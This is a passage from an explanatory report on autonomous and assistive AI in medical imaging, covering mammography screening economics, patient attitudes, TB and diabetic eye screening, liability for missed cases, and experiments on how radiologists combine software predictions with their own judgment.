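These models also depend on assumptions about how well software performs alone. The British one implies that software alone produces less health than software with one reader. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, software alone produces more health because it finds more cancers, and it is the more cost-effective option if a QALY is worth more than about 35,000 to 40,000 Singapore dollars. That result was most sensitive to small changes in specificity. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* found the largest savings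 in screening costs when software cleared scans scoring up to 7 and one radiologist read the rest. This gained 5.2 QALYs, about half the 10.8 gained in a scenario where two radiologists read scans scoring 8 to 10, so the loss may come partly from removing one of them.

Women also differ in how they weigh false alarms against missed cancers. The ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors made this argument in a Nature Medicine commentary, which Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) summarises. Software often turns a probability into a recommendation using a threshold that programmers have fixed, and the doctor may see neither. Creel and her co-authors propose that patients fill in a short questionnaire before the scan about their attitudes to false alarms, missed cancers and unnecessary treatment. The doctor would then see the probability and apply a threshold that suits the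 patient.

For example, one woman might think a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. She should come back for tests if her chance of cancer is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Another, who had a bad experience with an unnecessary biopsy, might think it is only 19 times as bad, so her threshold is 5%. If both have a 3% chance of cancer, the first should have more tests and the second should not. Software that applies the same threshold to both will make the wrong decision for one of them, however accurately it estimates their risk.

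Following each woman's preference works well for deciding whom to recall, because she bears the risks of both a missed cancer and a false alarm. It works less well for deciding which scans a radiologist should read. For the woman, the only downside of an additional reading is a slightly higher chance of a false alarm, so if she considers only herself, she will usually want one. But each reading takes up radiologist time that the health service and other patients need. A programme can reasonably let each woman influence her own recall threshold but set a common rule for which scans go unread, ideally after asking the women it screens.

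### What women say about software as the only reader

Most women in recent surveys do not want software to read their mammograms alone. In the newest study, *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, most women of screening age thought that only radiologists should read mammograms, without help from software. Women in most other countries are more favourable to software as an assistant. But according to the same study's review of earlier research, British women gave the least support to using software for triage, its role in AITIC, and the most to using it as an aid or as a replacement for one of the two readers.

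*Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* reports a 2024 survey of 1,534 patients at a clinic for people with breast symptoms. Of these patients, 66.9% disagreed with software being the only reader of their mammogram, and 66.1% would still prefer a radiologist if software proved more accurate. This preference is the most direct evidence that patients value a human reading for more than its accuracy. The evidence would be stronger if the question had said how much more accurate the software was. A patient might accept a radiologist who misses one more cancer in 100,000 scans but not one who misses one more in 1,000.

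Researchers in Dallas surveyed 924 patients at breast imaging clinics in 2023 and 2024, according to HealthDay's *Most Women Support AI Assistance in Mammogram Interpretation* (2026). The ASCO Post's *Most Patients Support Use of AI in Mammogram Readings Survey Reveals* reports that only 6.6% supported software as the sole reader, and almost 60% would rather wait longer for a radiologist than get an immediate answer from software. But 84% wanted a radiologist to review any scan in which software had found an abnormality, and in AITIC two radiologists would review such a scan. These patients might object less to software that only clears scans than to software that also decides who has an abnormality, but the published figures don't separate the two.

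Swedish women seem to be an exception. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* cites a study in which they strongly supported fully autonomous reading, although they trusted doctors and software together the most. Elsewhere the older results are similar to the recent ones. Fewer than 5% of 518 women in a survey described in RSNA's *Patients Support AI as Radiologist Backup in Screening Mammography* were comfortable with software alone. In a Dutch survey of over 900 women, more than 75% disapproved of it, according to Ridley, in *Are women ready for AI to read their mammograms?*

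In a Norwegian survey reported in AuntMinnie's *Women with AI knowledge more willing to be in AI imaging studies*, 30.2% of women said their biggest concern was machines taking over and a loss of human interaction, while 25.4% named a higher risk of overlooking cancer. Better evidence about accuracy could reassure the women who fear a missed cancer, but not those who worry about losing human contact. That worry may partly rest on a misunderstanding, since a woman with a clear mammogram usually never meets the radiologists who read it. She meets the radiographer who takes the images, and software that reads scans does not replace radiographers.

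Surveys like these are a poor basis for a permanent rule. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, an Australian study of women's preferences, notes that few participants knew that two people currently read their scans, and that attitudes can change when people learn more. Few people would turn down a radiologist if the question doesn't mention the other work the radiologist could do. A more informative survey would ask whether women prefer that radiologists spend the time reading these scans or doing biopsies, which would shorten the wait for a biopsy.

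### A right to refuse

If only some women object, a programme could let each woman decide. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. One reason they give is that physicians help patients form their own preferences and act on them. They also cite bias in AI systems and the difficulty of understanding how the systems reach their answers. They add that a patient can have rational concerns about AI's effects on society and may not want to contribute to those effects.

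The argument about physicians is strongest when a patient is choosing a treatment. A radiologist who spends 16 seconds on a scan, as was typical for those tagged as normal in PRAIM, cannot help a woman work out her preferences. Bias matters more in screening. A product that works well on average may work worse for women from groups that were rare in the data its makers used, and those women have a good reason to want a radiologist. The concern about society does not depend on accuracy. A woman may worry, for example, that radiologists will lose the skill to check the software, and knowing that her own scan was read accurately would not reassure her.

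The value of choice also supports a woman's right to refuse a software-only reading more directly than it supports a radiologist's claim to read the scan. A radiologist who prefers to trust her own eyes puts patients at risk, while a woman who refuses mainly risks her own health, much as a climber does when picking a partner. She may be choosing a worse method if the strategy with software finds more cancers. Her choice also has representative value, since it can express what she thinks about machines and medicine.

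The more women refuse, the more everyone else is affected. With AITIC's figures, clearing scans by software saves about 12,700 readings per 10,000 women. If one woman in ten insisted on ordinary double reading, the programme would still save about 11,500. If 66.9% did, the share that objected in the clinic survey, it would save only about 4,200. A health service short of radiologists might then reasonably make the women who refuse wait longer for their results, and almost 60% of the Dallas patients said they would accept that. Women can't refuse if they don't know that nobody will read their scans, so the programme has to tell them beforehand.

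### The proposal in New York

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, which has 11 hospitals. On 25 March 2026, a few days after the AITIC results came out, he said he was ready to use software without a radiologist. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists with AI* reports that he told a panel organised by Crain's New York Business that the system could replace "a great deal" of its radiologists if regulators allowed it. Software would read the scans first, and radiologists would check the ones it found abnormal. Katz expected major savings and better access to breast screening, and he asked the other hospital heads whether there was any reason not to push for a change in New York's rules.

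David Lubarsky, who heads the Westchester Medical Center network, said that his hospitals' software was better than human readers. He said that for women who are not at high risk, a negative result is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That rate is low partly because few screened women have cancer. In AITIC, double reading found 63 cancers per 10,000 women, so declaring all of them healthy without looking would be wrong only about 63 times. At that cancer rate, 3 wrong results per 10,000 would mean that the software misses roughly one cancer in 20. That would still be very good, but the figure depends on how the hospitals looked for missed cancers, and it leaves out false alarms.

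Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt to let software read alone would immediately lead to injuries and deaths. AITIC gives some reason to doubt this, at least for low-scoring scans, since the strategy with software found more cancers overall. But in AITIC, two radiologists read every scan that the software did not clear. If only one radiologist checked the abnormal scans in New York, Katz's plan would be closer to the cheapest scenario in the Swedish model, which lost about half of the health gained. The comparison is imperfect because American hospitals normally use one reader already.

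Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, questioned the savings. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a report from a radiology conference in April, he said that radiologists' pay was less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing all of them would save less than $92 million, while the department expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. He also thought neither the technology nor the law was ready. His figures weaken the argument that the software would save money, but not the argument that it would improve access, because a hospital can lack radiologists however little of its budget they take up. The shortage may also last. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the number of American radiologists has grown since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that software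 would soon replace them.

In a statement of 6 April, the union for doctors in Katz's hospitals raised a different objection, calling on the hospitals to "value healers over algorithms" (Doctors Council, 2026). It welcomed technology that strengthens physicians' expertise and judgement without replacing them. This objection concerns the value of human choice more directly than those about safety or money. But it is the weakest of the three if it means that physicians' judgement should be protected even where patients would do better without it. The union gave no evidence that patients would do worse without that judgement.

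Its members' patients have a better argument. If public hospitals used software alone while private ones kept their radiologists, poorer women could reasonably take the difference as a sign that they matter less, even if the software was just as accurate. NYC Health + Hospitals serves many people who cannot easily go elsewhere, and in the Dallas survey, patients at the clinic for people with little or no insurance were less likely to accept software than those at the academic hospital. Offering a radiologist's reading to any woman who asks, at no extra charge, would remove much of the objection.

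## X-rays and eye photographs that software reads alone

Katz needs New York to change its rules before software can clear mammograms without a radiologist. Health authorities have already accepted software reading some other images alone. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised software that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended allowing software to replace the people who read chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening. Since 2022 European hospitals have also been able to use software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself. As in AITIC, nobody checks the images that the software clears, though the people it flags get follow-up.

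### Tuberculosis screening where radiologists are scarce

Tuberculosis (TB) is curable, but health services have to find the people who have it. According to WHO figures in Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world's deadliest infectious disease leaves* (2026), about 10.7 million people fell ill with TB in 2024, health services detected 8.3 million of them, and 1.23 million people died. Chest X-rays can help find the other 2.4 million, but a person or software has to read them. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2026) reports that some settings have as few as one radiologist per million people.

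The software gives each X-ray a score for signs of TB. If the score is above the programme's threshold, the person gives a sample, usually sputum, for a laboratory test that should confirm TB before treatment starts. WHO's recommendation covers people aged 15 and over in populations where WHO recommends screening. WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Its recommendation is conditional, which means it is not mandatory (Scott, 2025).

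WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains how its expert panel reached this view. The panel looked at three independent evaluations of the same three products, without knowing which product was which. It compared each product's specificity with that of human readers, at the threshold where the software found about 90% of people with TB. It did this separately for screening, where fewer than 5% of people typically have TB, and for triage of people who come to a clinic ill, where 10% to 20% do.

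| Use | Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Software | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Screening | People | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Triage | Software | 90–91% | 25–79% |
| Triage | People | 89–96% | 36–63% |

The ranges overlap so much that the panel saw little difference between software and people. In the screening evaluations, neither reached the 70% specificity that WHO wants from a screening test. The panel added that in many places general practitioners without radiology training read the X-rays, so software may compare better in practice than it did here.

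Suppose a mobile clinic X-rays 1,000 people, 20 of whom have TB, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. It flags 18 of the 20, along with 392 people who don't have TB. Treating everyone flagged would give those 392 people drugs they don't need. The laboratory test can rule out TB in nearly all of them first, so a false alarm usually leads only to a test and some worry.

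A human reader at the top of the range would find 18 or 19 of the 20. But if the clinic has nobody to read X-rays, it will probably have to ask people about symptoms such as cough, fever and weight loss. In the studies that WHO pooled, those questions identified 71% of people with TB, or about 14 of the 20, with nearly as many false alarms. Software would therefore find about four more people with TB in this clinic than the questions would, even though it would find no more than a good radiologist.

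The two people whose TB was missed can't complain that a radiologist would have found it, because there was no radiologist. They might complain that their government should have trained more radiologists, but withholding the software would not increase the number of radiologists.

This argument depends on the clinic being able to keep the software, because a programme that lets its licence lapse may go back to taking X-rays that nobody reads. CHAI says many programmes face renewal prices they cannot afford, partly because donors have cut funding. In July 2026, CHAI and the health agency Unitaid announced agreements with two suppliers that lower the annual fee per X-ray machine from $7,000–$12,000 to $2,500–$2,850.

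### Choosing a threshold in Manila

The software's accuracy varies between places even at the same threshold, so WHO advises each programme to set its own threshold. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how a project in Tondo, Manila, did this. Before the software arrived, radiologists on site sent 35% of people for a sputum test. The project started with a threshold of 25, at which the software would refer the same share. After two weeks referrals had risen to 37.5%, so staff raised the threshold to 28.

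Eight months later, 32.6% of people were getting a referral, and 4.9% of everyone screened tested positive. The project raised the threshold again, to 32. The referral rate fell below 25%, and the share testing positive fell to 4.2%. Over the whole year, the project screened 14,739 people and found 633 with TB.

For every 1,000 people screened, the last change saved at least 76 tests, and the project found 7 fewer people with TB. So around one in 11 of the people it stopped testing may have had the disease, though this estimate is rough because the project screened different people in the two periods. Still, it shows that a threshold set to save tests can leave infectious people untreated. That may be the right decision only if the laboratory cannot handle more samples or the project can find more cases by spending the money elsewhere.

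Staff no longer judged individual X-rays, but they still decided how many missed cases to accept. This is why Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, call the threshold a programmatic decision. They also warn that one threshold may not suit everyone. People who have had TB before may get high scores because of old damage, while TB can be harder to detect in older people and people with HIV because it can look unusual.

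Cheaper tests could justify a lower threshold, because if each false alarm costs less to check, a programme can afford more false alarms and miss fewer people. allAfrica's *WHO Recommends New Diagnostic Tools to Help End TB* reports that in March 2026 WHO recommended portable tests that give a result in less than an hour and cost less than half as much as many existing tests. WHO also recommended tongue swabs for people who cannot produce sputum.

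### What WHO has recommended since

WHO (2024), a draft specification for companies seeking WHO approval, covers only products that replace a human reader, not those that assist one. Trained radiographers still take the X-rays and check that the images are good enough. In June 2025 WHO announced that six products had met its standards after an independent assessment, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO (2025), a guideline on TB and other illnesses, kept the 2021 recommendation, which is still conditional.

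WHO has not extended its recommendation of the software to children under 15. TB often looks different on children's X-rays than on adults', and Nguyen and colleagues think makers will probably have to train the software on children's images first.

Most of the evidence is still about finding cases. Nguyen and colleagues say there is limited evidence that using the software leads to more cures or better survival, since patients also need a laboratory test and treatment. Some people with TB also have X-rays that look normal, and neither a person nor software could find these cases from the X-ray. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* reports that, across 17 surveys, X-rays were abnormal in an average of 83% of people with confirmed TB.

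The software that WHO assessed checks X-rays only for TB, which makes it easier to test. But it may clear a man who has lung cancer because he does not have TB. WHO regards the consequences of missing another disease as ethically different for people who seek care and people who don't. Someone who accepts a TB check from a van gets the check she was offered, but a man who comes to a clinic with a cough wants to know what is wrong with him, so he needs a doctor to investigate further if the software clears his X-ray. Unitaid says that radiologists and other specialists are still needed to tell diseases apart.

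### Eye photographs in primary care

In diabetic retinopathy, high blood sugar damages the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, and can eventually cause blindness. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that leading medical societies recommend a yearly eye exam for people with diabetes. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, systematic screening prevents 95% of the vision loss, but specialists are scarce, some physicians do not refer their patients, and some patients do not go.

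IDx-DR, which its American maker now sells as LumineticsCore, lets ordinary clinics do the exam. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software gives a result without a specialist. It was the first product of this kind that the FDA authorised. Robeznieks writes in *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution* that a computer makes the diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the software's use more narrowly, as identifying patients who should see a specialist.

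*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the trial the FDA relied on, which included 900 people with diabetes but no history of retinopathy. After standardised training, staff at primary care clinics used the software to check whether each patient had more than mild retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina in at least one eye. Certified photographers also took wider, three-dimensional photographs and detailed scans of the retina, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them.

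The software's sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both estimates were above the targets set in advance, 85% and 82.5%, though the true sensitivity could be slightly below its target. The software could give an answer for 96.1% of participants. The trial measured the software's accuracy against expert grading of better images, so it does not show whether an ophthalmologist in ordinary practice would do better.

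In the trial, 23.8% of participants had the disease. Among 1,000 such patients with readable photographs, the software would flag about 208 of the 238 who had it and miss 30. It would also flag about 71 people without it, who would make up a quarter of the roughly 279 people a specialist then examined. The 30 missed patients would be told they were fine, and their disease would go undetected until their next yearly exam or until their sight got worse.

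If half of the 1,000 patients would otherwise have had no exam, a perfect specialist would find about 119 of the 238 cases, while software that examined everyone would find 208. The software would be less accurate than the specialist but would find more cases because it examined more people. This would hold as long as fewer than about 87% of patients saw a specialist.

### Whether more patients get examined

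A randomised trial called ACCESS tested whether software increases the number of exams. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, it raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%. But a completed exam is only useful if patients with a bad result then see a specialist. The software's maker, Digital Diagnostics, lists a study in *Clinical Ophthalmology* titled *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program*. It also lists a randomised trial on the productivity of specialist clinics, and reports a 40% increase in Bangladesh in one of its headlines.

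Part of the benefit may come from having a camera in the clinic. Staff could also send the photographs to a human reader elsewhere. Clinics have tried this with varying success, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. Software adds an immediate answer, so a doctor can make a referral before the patient goes home. To separate the camera's effect from the software's, researchers would have to photograph everyone at the clinic and randomly assign the photographs to software or to a remote reader.

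KFF Health News reports that adoption has been slow because of problems with insurance, equipment and regulation, among other things. One group of clinics did about 700 exams in a year and referred nearly a quarter of the patients. Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore, reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used it, and in September 2025 the company posted news of its use at Banner Health, an American hospital system.

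Developers are also trying to make the exam easier to offer. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which the maker tested at eight American clinics in 2023. This version needs one photograph per eye instead of two, but the photograph covers less of the retina. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, tested a rival product, AEYE-DS, in three studies with more than 1,200 patients. Several of these researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS, so it has an interest in the result, as the maker of the handheld version did in its own test.

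### Normal chest X-rays in Europe

In Copenhagen's hospitals, the alternative to having software read a chest X-ray is having a radiologist read it. The Lithuanian company Oxipit presents its product, ChestLink, as a way to save radiologists' time. ChestLink sends the hospital a finished report on each X-ray it classifies as normal with high confidence, and radiologists read the rest. MedImaging (2022) called it the first fully autonomous imaging product with a CE mark, which is required to sell a medical device in the European Union.

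ChestLink must check whether an X-ray shows anything wrong at all, which is a much broader task than checking for TB, so it is extremely cautious about clearing X-rays. The table compares a study in the Copenhagen region with a study of Finnish primary care. AuntMinnie and Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describe the Copenhagen study, and the Finnish study is on Oxipit's website. The Finnish counts in the last three rows and the number of abnormal X-rays cleared in Copenhagen are calculated from the published percentages.

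| | Copenhagen region | Finnish primary care |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,529 | 9,579 |
| Normal according to radiologists | 429 | 4,644 |
| Normal and cleared by ChestLink | 120 | about 1,690 |
| Share of all X-rays | 7.8% | about 18% |
| Abnormal but cleared by ChestLink | about 10 | about 10 |

In the Copenhagen study, ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.1% for abnormal X-rays, nearly 27 points higher than the radiologists' original reports. This doesn't show that it reads X-rays better than radiologists do, because it sent about 1,400 of the 1,529 X-rays to a radiologist, including 309 normal ones. Software that sent every X-ray to a radiologist would have a sensitivity of 100%. A fairer test is whether the X-rays it cleared were safe to clear. About one in 13 of those had some abnormality, but Plesner, one of the researchers, told Health Imaging that the team found no major mistakes.

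Oxipit says ChestLink may automate between 15% and 40% of daily reporting. The Finnish result is near the bottom of that range, and the Copenhagen result is below it. Even among Copenhagen outpatients, whose X-rays are more often normal, the share was 11.6%, according to RSNA. Oxipit first runs the software on a hospital's past X-rays to see what share it could clear, so the hospital can find out in advance whether the saving is worthwhile.

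Both studies used X-rays that people had already reported. So did a British comparison with 82,761 reports, described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. None of the three can show what happens when patients and doctors rely on the software's report. The Copenhagen researchers suggested a larger prospective study in which radiologists would still review the X-rays that ChestLink had cleared. That would reveal the software's mistakes in everyday use before they harmed patients.

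ChestLink is still on sale. Sectra, a Swedish imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 and is continuing to develop the product, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. In *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, Sectra recommends it for departments that already use the software with some human checking and are ready to take normal X-rays off the radiologists' list. It is unclear how many departments have done so.

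### What happens to a missed case

All three uses have a check on false alarms. They differ more in what would happen without the software and in how soon someone could discover a missed case.

| | TB screening | Diabetic eye exams | Normal chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely alternative | Questions about symptoms, or no screening | A specialist, or no exam | A radiologist |
| Who checks a flagged case | Laboratory | Eye specialist | Radiologist |
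| Next chance to find a missed case | Worse symptoms or another screening | Next yearly exam | Patient returns to the doctor |

A missed case of TB is worse than a missed case of retinopathy in one respect, because the patient can go on infecting other people. But this is also a reason to screen more people. Software that misses one case in ten will find far more infectious patients than a slightly better human reader if it lets a programme screen twice as many people.

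The retinopathy patient has a different complaint, because an all-clear from the software may persuade her to skip a specialist appointment she would otherwise have kept, and the damage to her sight may be permanent. The software can therefore make some patients worse off even if it helps patients as a group. Clinics could reduce this harm by telling patients that the software misses about one case in eight and that they should see a specialist if their sight changes.

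A miss is hardest to excuse on a chest X-ray, because a radiologist was available to read it. But the doctor who ordered the X-ray still knows the patient's symptoms. If a patient keeps coughing up blood after ChestLink has reported a normal X-ray, that symptom, which the software didn't use, gives the doctor a reason to order more tests. The patient is worse off if the doctor treats the report as conclusive.

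### The responsibility gap

Suppose the software finds no disease in a man's eye photographs and he later loses the sight in one eye. The nurse who took the photographs was not trained to read them, and his doctor never looked at them. The engineers could not have predicted the software's result for him, because this kind of software learns from examples instead of following rules they wrote. If it is unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control, there may be nobody he can fairly blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and some see it as a reason to keep serious decisions with people, who can be held responsible for them.

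The engineers could foresee that the software would make mistakes, though, even if they couldn't foresee this one. The maker, the FDA and the clinics knew from the trial that it would miss about 13% of cases. They can be to blame if that rate was too high for the purpose, or if a clinic used the software on patients for whom nobody had tested it. The same is true of the people who choose a threshold for TB screening, since they know roughly how many people they will miss, though not which ones.

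Sometimes everyone will have chosen well and the man will still lose his sight, and nobody will be to blame. This also happens with human readers. A careful radiologist can miss a faint tumour without being negligent, and a patient who never got an exam may have nobody in particular to blame either. It would be odd to refuse a patient an exam that could save his sight because nobody would be to blame if it failed.

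He may still need money, and compensation does not have to depend on blame. A maker can agree in advance to pay for its product's errors. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR has accepted contractual liability in place of the clinicians, and calls this innovative but exceptional. The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, has co-written a paper on liability, regulation and costs for autonomous AI, according to Digital Diagnostics (2023). The company has a commercial reason to accept liability, since doctors are more likely to use software if they do not have to pay for its mistakes.

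How much this helps the patient depends on what counts as an error. Among the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, the software misses 30 who have the disease. A maker that compensated everyone harmed by such a miss would have to include the cost in the price of the exam. If it paid only when the software was defective, most of the 30 would get nothing, because the software already missed about 13% of cases when the FDA authorised it.

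Liability could also change the threshold. In Ahsen and colleagues' model, a hospital facing lower legal costs would tolerate more missed cancers. A software maker that pays for missed cases but not false alarms has the opposite incentive, and could protect itself by sending too many healthy people to specialists. An agreement on liability should therefore also limit false alarms.

The arrangement for IDx-DR does not protect patients elsewhere. The annual fee that CHAI negotiated for TB software covers installation, training, updates and maintenance, but CHAI does not mention compensation for missed cases. No radiologist reads the X-rays that ChestLink reports as normal, so a hospital should agree with the maker on who will pay for a mistake before it stops checking these reports.

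Patients also need to find out when the software has made a mistake. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that taking the clinician out of the process removes a continual source of feedback. If nobody looks at the cleared photographs, a patient who loses her sight two years later may never learn that the disease was already visible in hers. A clinic could have a specialist read a random sample of the cleared photographs. Based on the IDx-DR trial's figures, about 4 in every 100 cleared patients would have the disease, so even a few hundred photographs would show whether the software was missing more cases than it should. The clinic could then call the affected patients back.

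## When the radiologist and the software disagree

With most approved medical software, a radiologist compares the software's answer with her own and makes the final decision. In principle, she can use the software's help and still correct its mistakes, which nobody is there to do when software reads an X-ray alone. How well this works in practice depends on what she does when the two answers differ.

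Suppose a radiologist and a piece of software each decide whether 1,000 chest X-rays show a certain abnormality. The numbers are invented.

| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| Radiologist wrong | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The radiologist and the software disagree about 150 X-rays, and the software is right about 100 of them. If she always accepted its answer, there would be 900 correct readings, an outcome gain of 50 over her own. If she could always tell which of them was right, there would be 950. Suppose instead that she overrules the software in half of the disagreements but cannot tell when it is wrong. She then corrects 25 of its mistakes and rejects 50 of its correct answers, which leaves 875 correct readings and half of the outcome gain. If all mistakes are equally bad, overruling the software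 improves the results only when she is right more than half of the time she does it. The recruiters who overruled a hiring test's ratings seem not to have been right that often.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how professional radiologists use software predictions in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. They saw the X-ray alone, with the software's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The software, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave a probability for each abnormality, but it could not use the history.

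Radiologists vary widely in skill, so the researchers compared each one's readings under different conditions. Most of the 227 radiologists read a different group of cases in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget the earlier readings. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the predictions and then with them.

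Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest specialists, who read every X-ray together with the patient's history. The researchers counted an abnormality as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%.

The two broad findings in the main analysis are cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a patient with the abnormality gets a higher score than a patient without it. The software reached 0.85, and a statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' estimates reached 0.88. So the radiologists had information that the software lacked, and an ideal reader using both sources would have been more accurate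 than either alone.

The actual radiologists did not improve on average when they saw the software's predictions. The predictions did influence them, since the average gap between their estimates and the software's shrank by 18.3%. They also took about 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists became more accurate when the software gave an abnormality a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave a middling one. With the predictions, accuracy rose among radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure and fell among those who would otherwise have been confident that the patient was healthy.

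### Two mistakes in using the prediction

Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist changes her mind with this formula:

log(final odds) = b × log(L) + d × log(own odds).

The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). L, the strength of the software's evidence, is how many times more likely the software's score is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the software's evidence (b) and their own (d). The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so radiologists gave the software's evidence far less weight than their own.

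Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, which is odds of 0.25, and the software's score is four times as likely in patients who have the abnormality as in those who don't. If the score is entirely new evidence, her odds should rise to 1, a probability of 50%. With the estimated weights, her probability rises only to about 30%. She moves in the right direction but mistakenly ignores some of the information in the score.

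The other mistake radiologists made was to treat the software's score as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had read. This can leave a radiologist worse off than if she had never seen the score. Suppose 10% of patients have the abnormality, and a radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow puts the chance at 60%. The software's score is 30%. That seems to support her because it is well above 10%, so she becomes more confident. But the software would probably have given a real abnormality a much higher score, so she should have become less confident.

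In the experiment, when the software gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. The table groups the readings by how far a radiologist should have moved her estimate, compared with how far she would move it if she treated the software's score as separate evidence. Error is the distance between her probability and the specialists' verdict, which is counted as 0 or 1.

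| How far she should have moved | Share of readings | Change in average error with software |
|---|---|---|
| The same direction, at least as far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| The same direction, but less far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| The opposite direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The large improvement in a quarter of the readings roughly cancels the smaller harm in the rest. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) have since built a general theory around the same mistake. In their model, the overlap between the person's information and the software's helps determine whether advice improves or worsens the person's decisions.

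Ignorance of the software is not an obvious explanation. Before starting, the radiologists had read about its performance and seen its output for 50 example patients, and only 16% of them later called it inaccurate. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. But the radiologists didn't have months of feedback to learn from, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training would help.

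### Assigning each X-ray to one reader

If radiologists are bad at combining their own judgment with the software's prediction, a hospital may do better by keeping the two apart. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI". They calculated who should read each X-ray for cloudy areas in the lungs, given the software's score. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and, based on the radiologists' own decisions, that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed case. If a missed case costs less than about $100, the software should read nearly all the X-rays. If a missed case costs a very large amount, radiologists should read about half of them, mostly without seeing the software's prediction.

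This resembles Ahsen and colleagues' plan for dividing mammograms between radiologists and software, except that it also hides the software's prediction from the radiologist. If she were an ideal reasoner, hiding it would make no sense, and under the same calculation she would see it in most of the cases she reads.

The result is limited because the software dates from 2019 and the calculation deals with one abnormality at a time, whereas a radiologist has to consider the whole chest. The readers also knew that no patient's treatment depended on their readings. The first version, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), was a working paper without peer review, though other researchers have since reanalysed the data.

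In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, a reanalysis covering 15 findings instead of two, Martin (2026) found that average accuracy rose slightly with the software, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those who were better calibrated also gained more, meaning those whose confidence matched their accuracy (for example, 90% sure on average and right 90% of the time). But radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved by only about half a percentage point more, and the association was not statistically significant under some other reasonable measures. The effect is too small and uncertain for a hospital to use calibration to decide who should see the software's answers.

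### Later work on dividing decisions

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the division directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), using fact-checking by members of the public instead of radiology. Participants, who could search the web, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The software was GPT-4o, one of the best language models at the time, without web access.

The method needs only one curve from the data, V(x), which is the share of statements that people classify correctly when shown the software's probability x that the statement is true. Software that decides alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, and it should decide alone wherever that number is above V(x). People should decide when x is between 0.33 and 0.69. At x = 0.5, for example, the software would be right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. Outside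 that range, people who saw the software's probability did worse than if they had simply followed it.

The researchers used this curve to design several arrangements, which they then tried out on new participants.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the software's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the software's probability | 72.3% |
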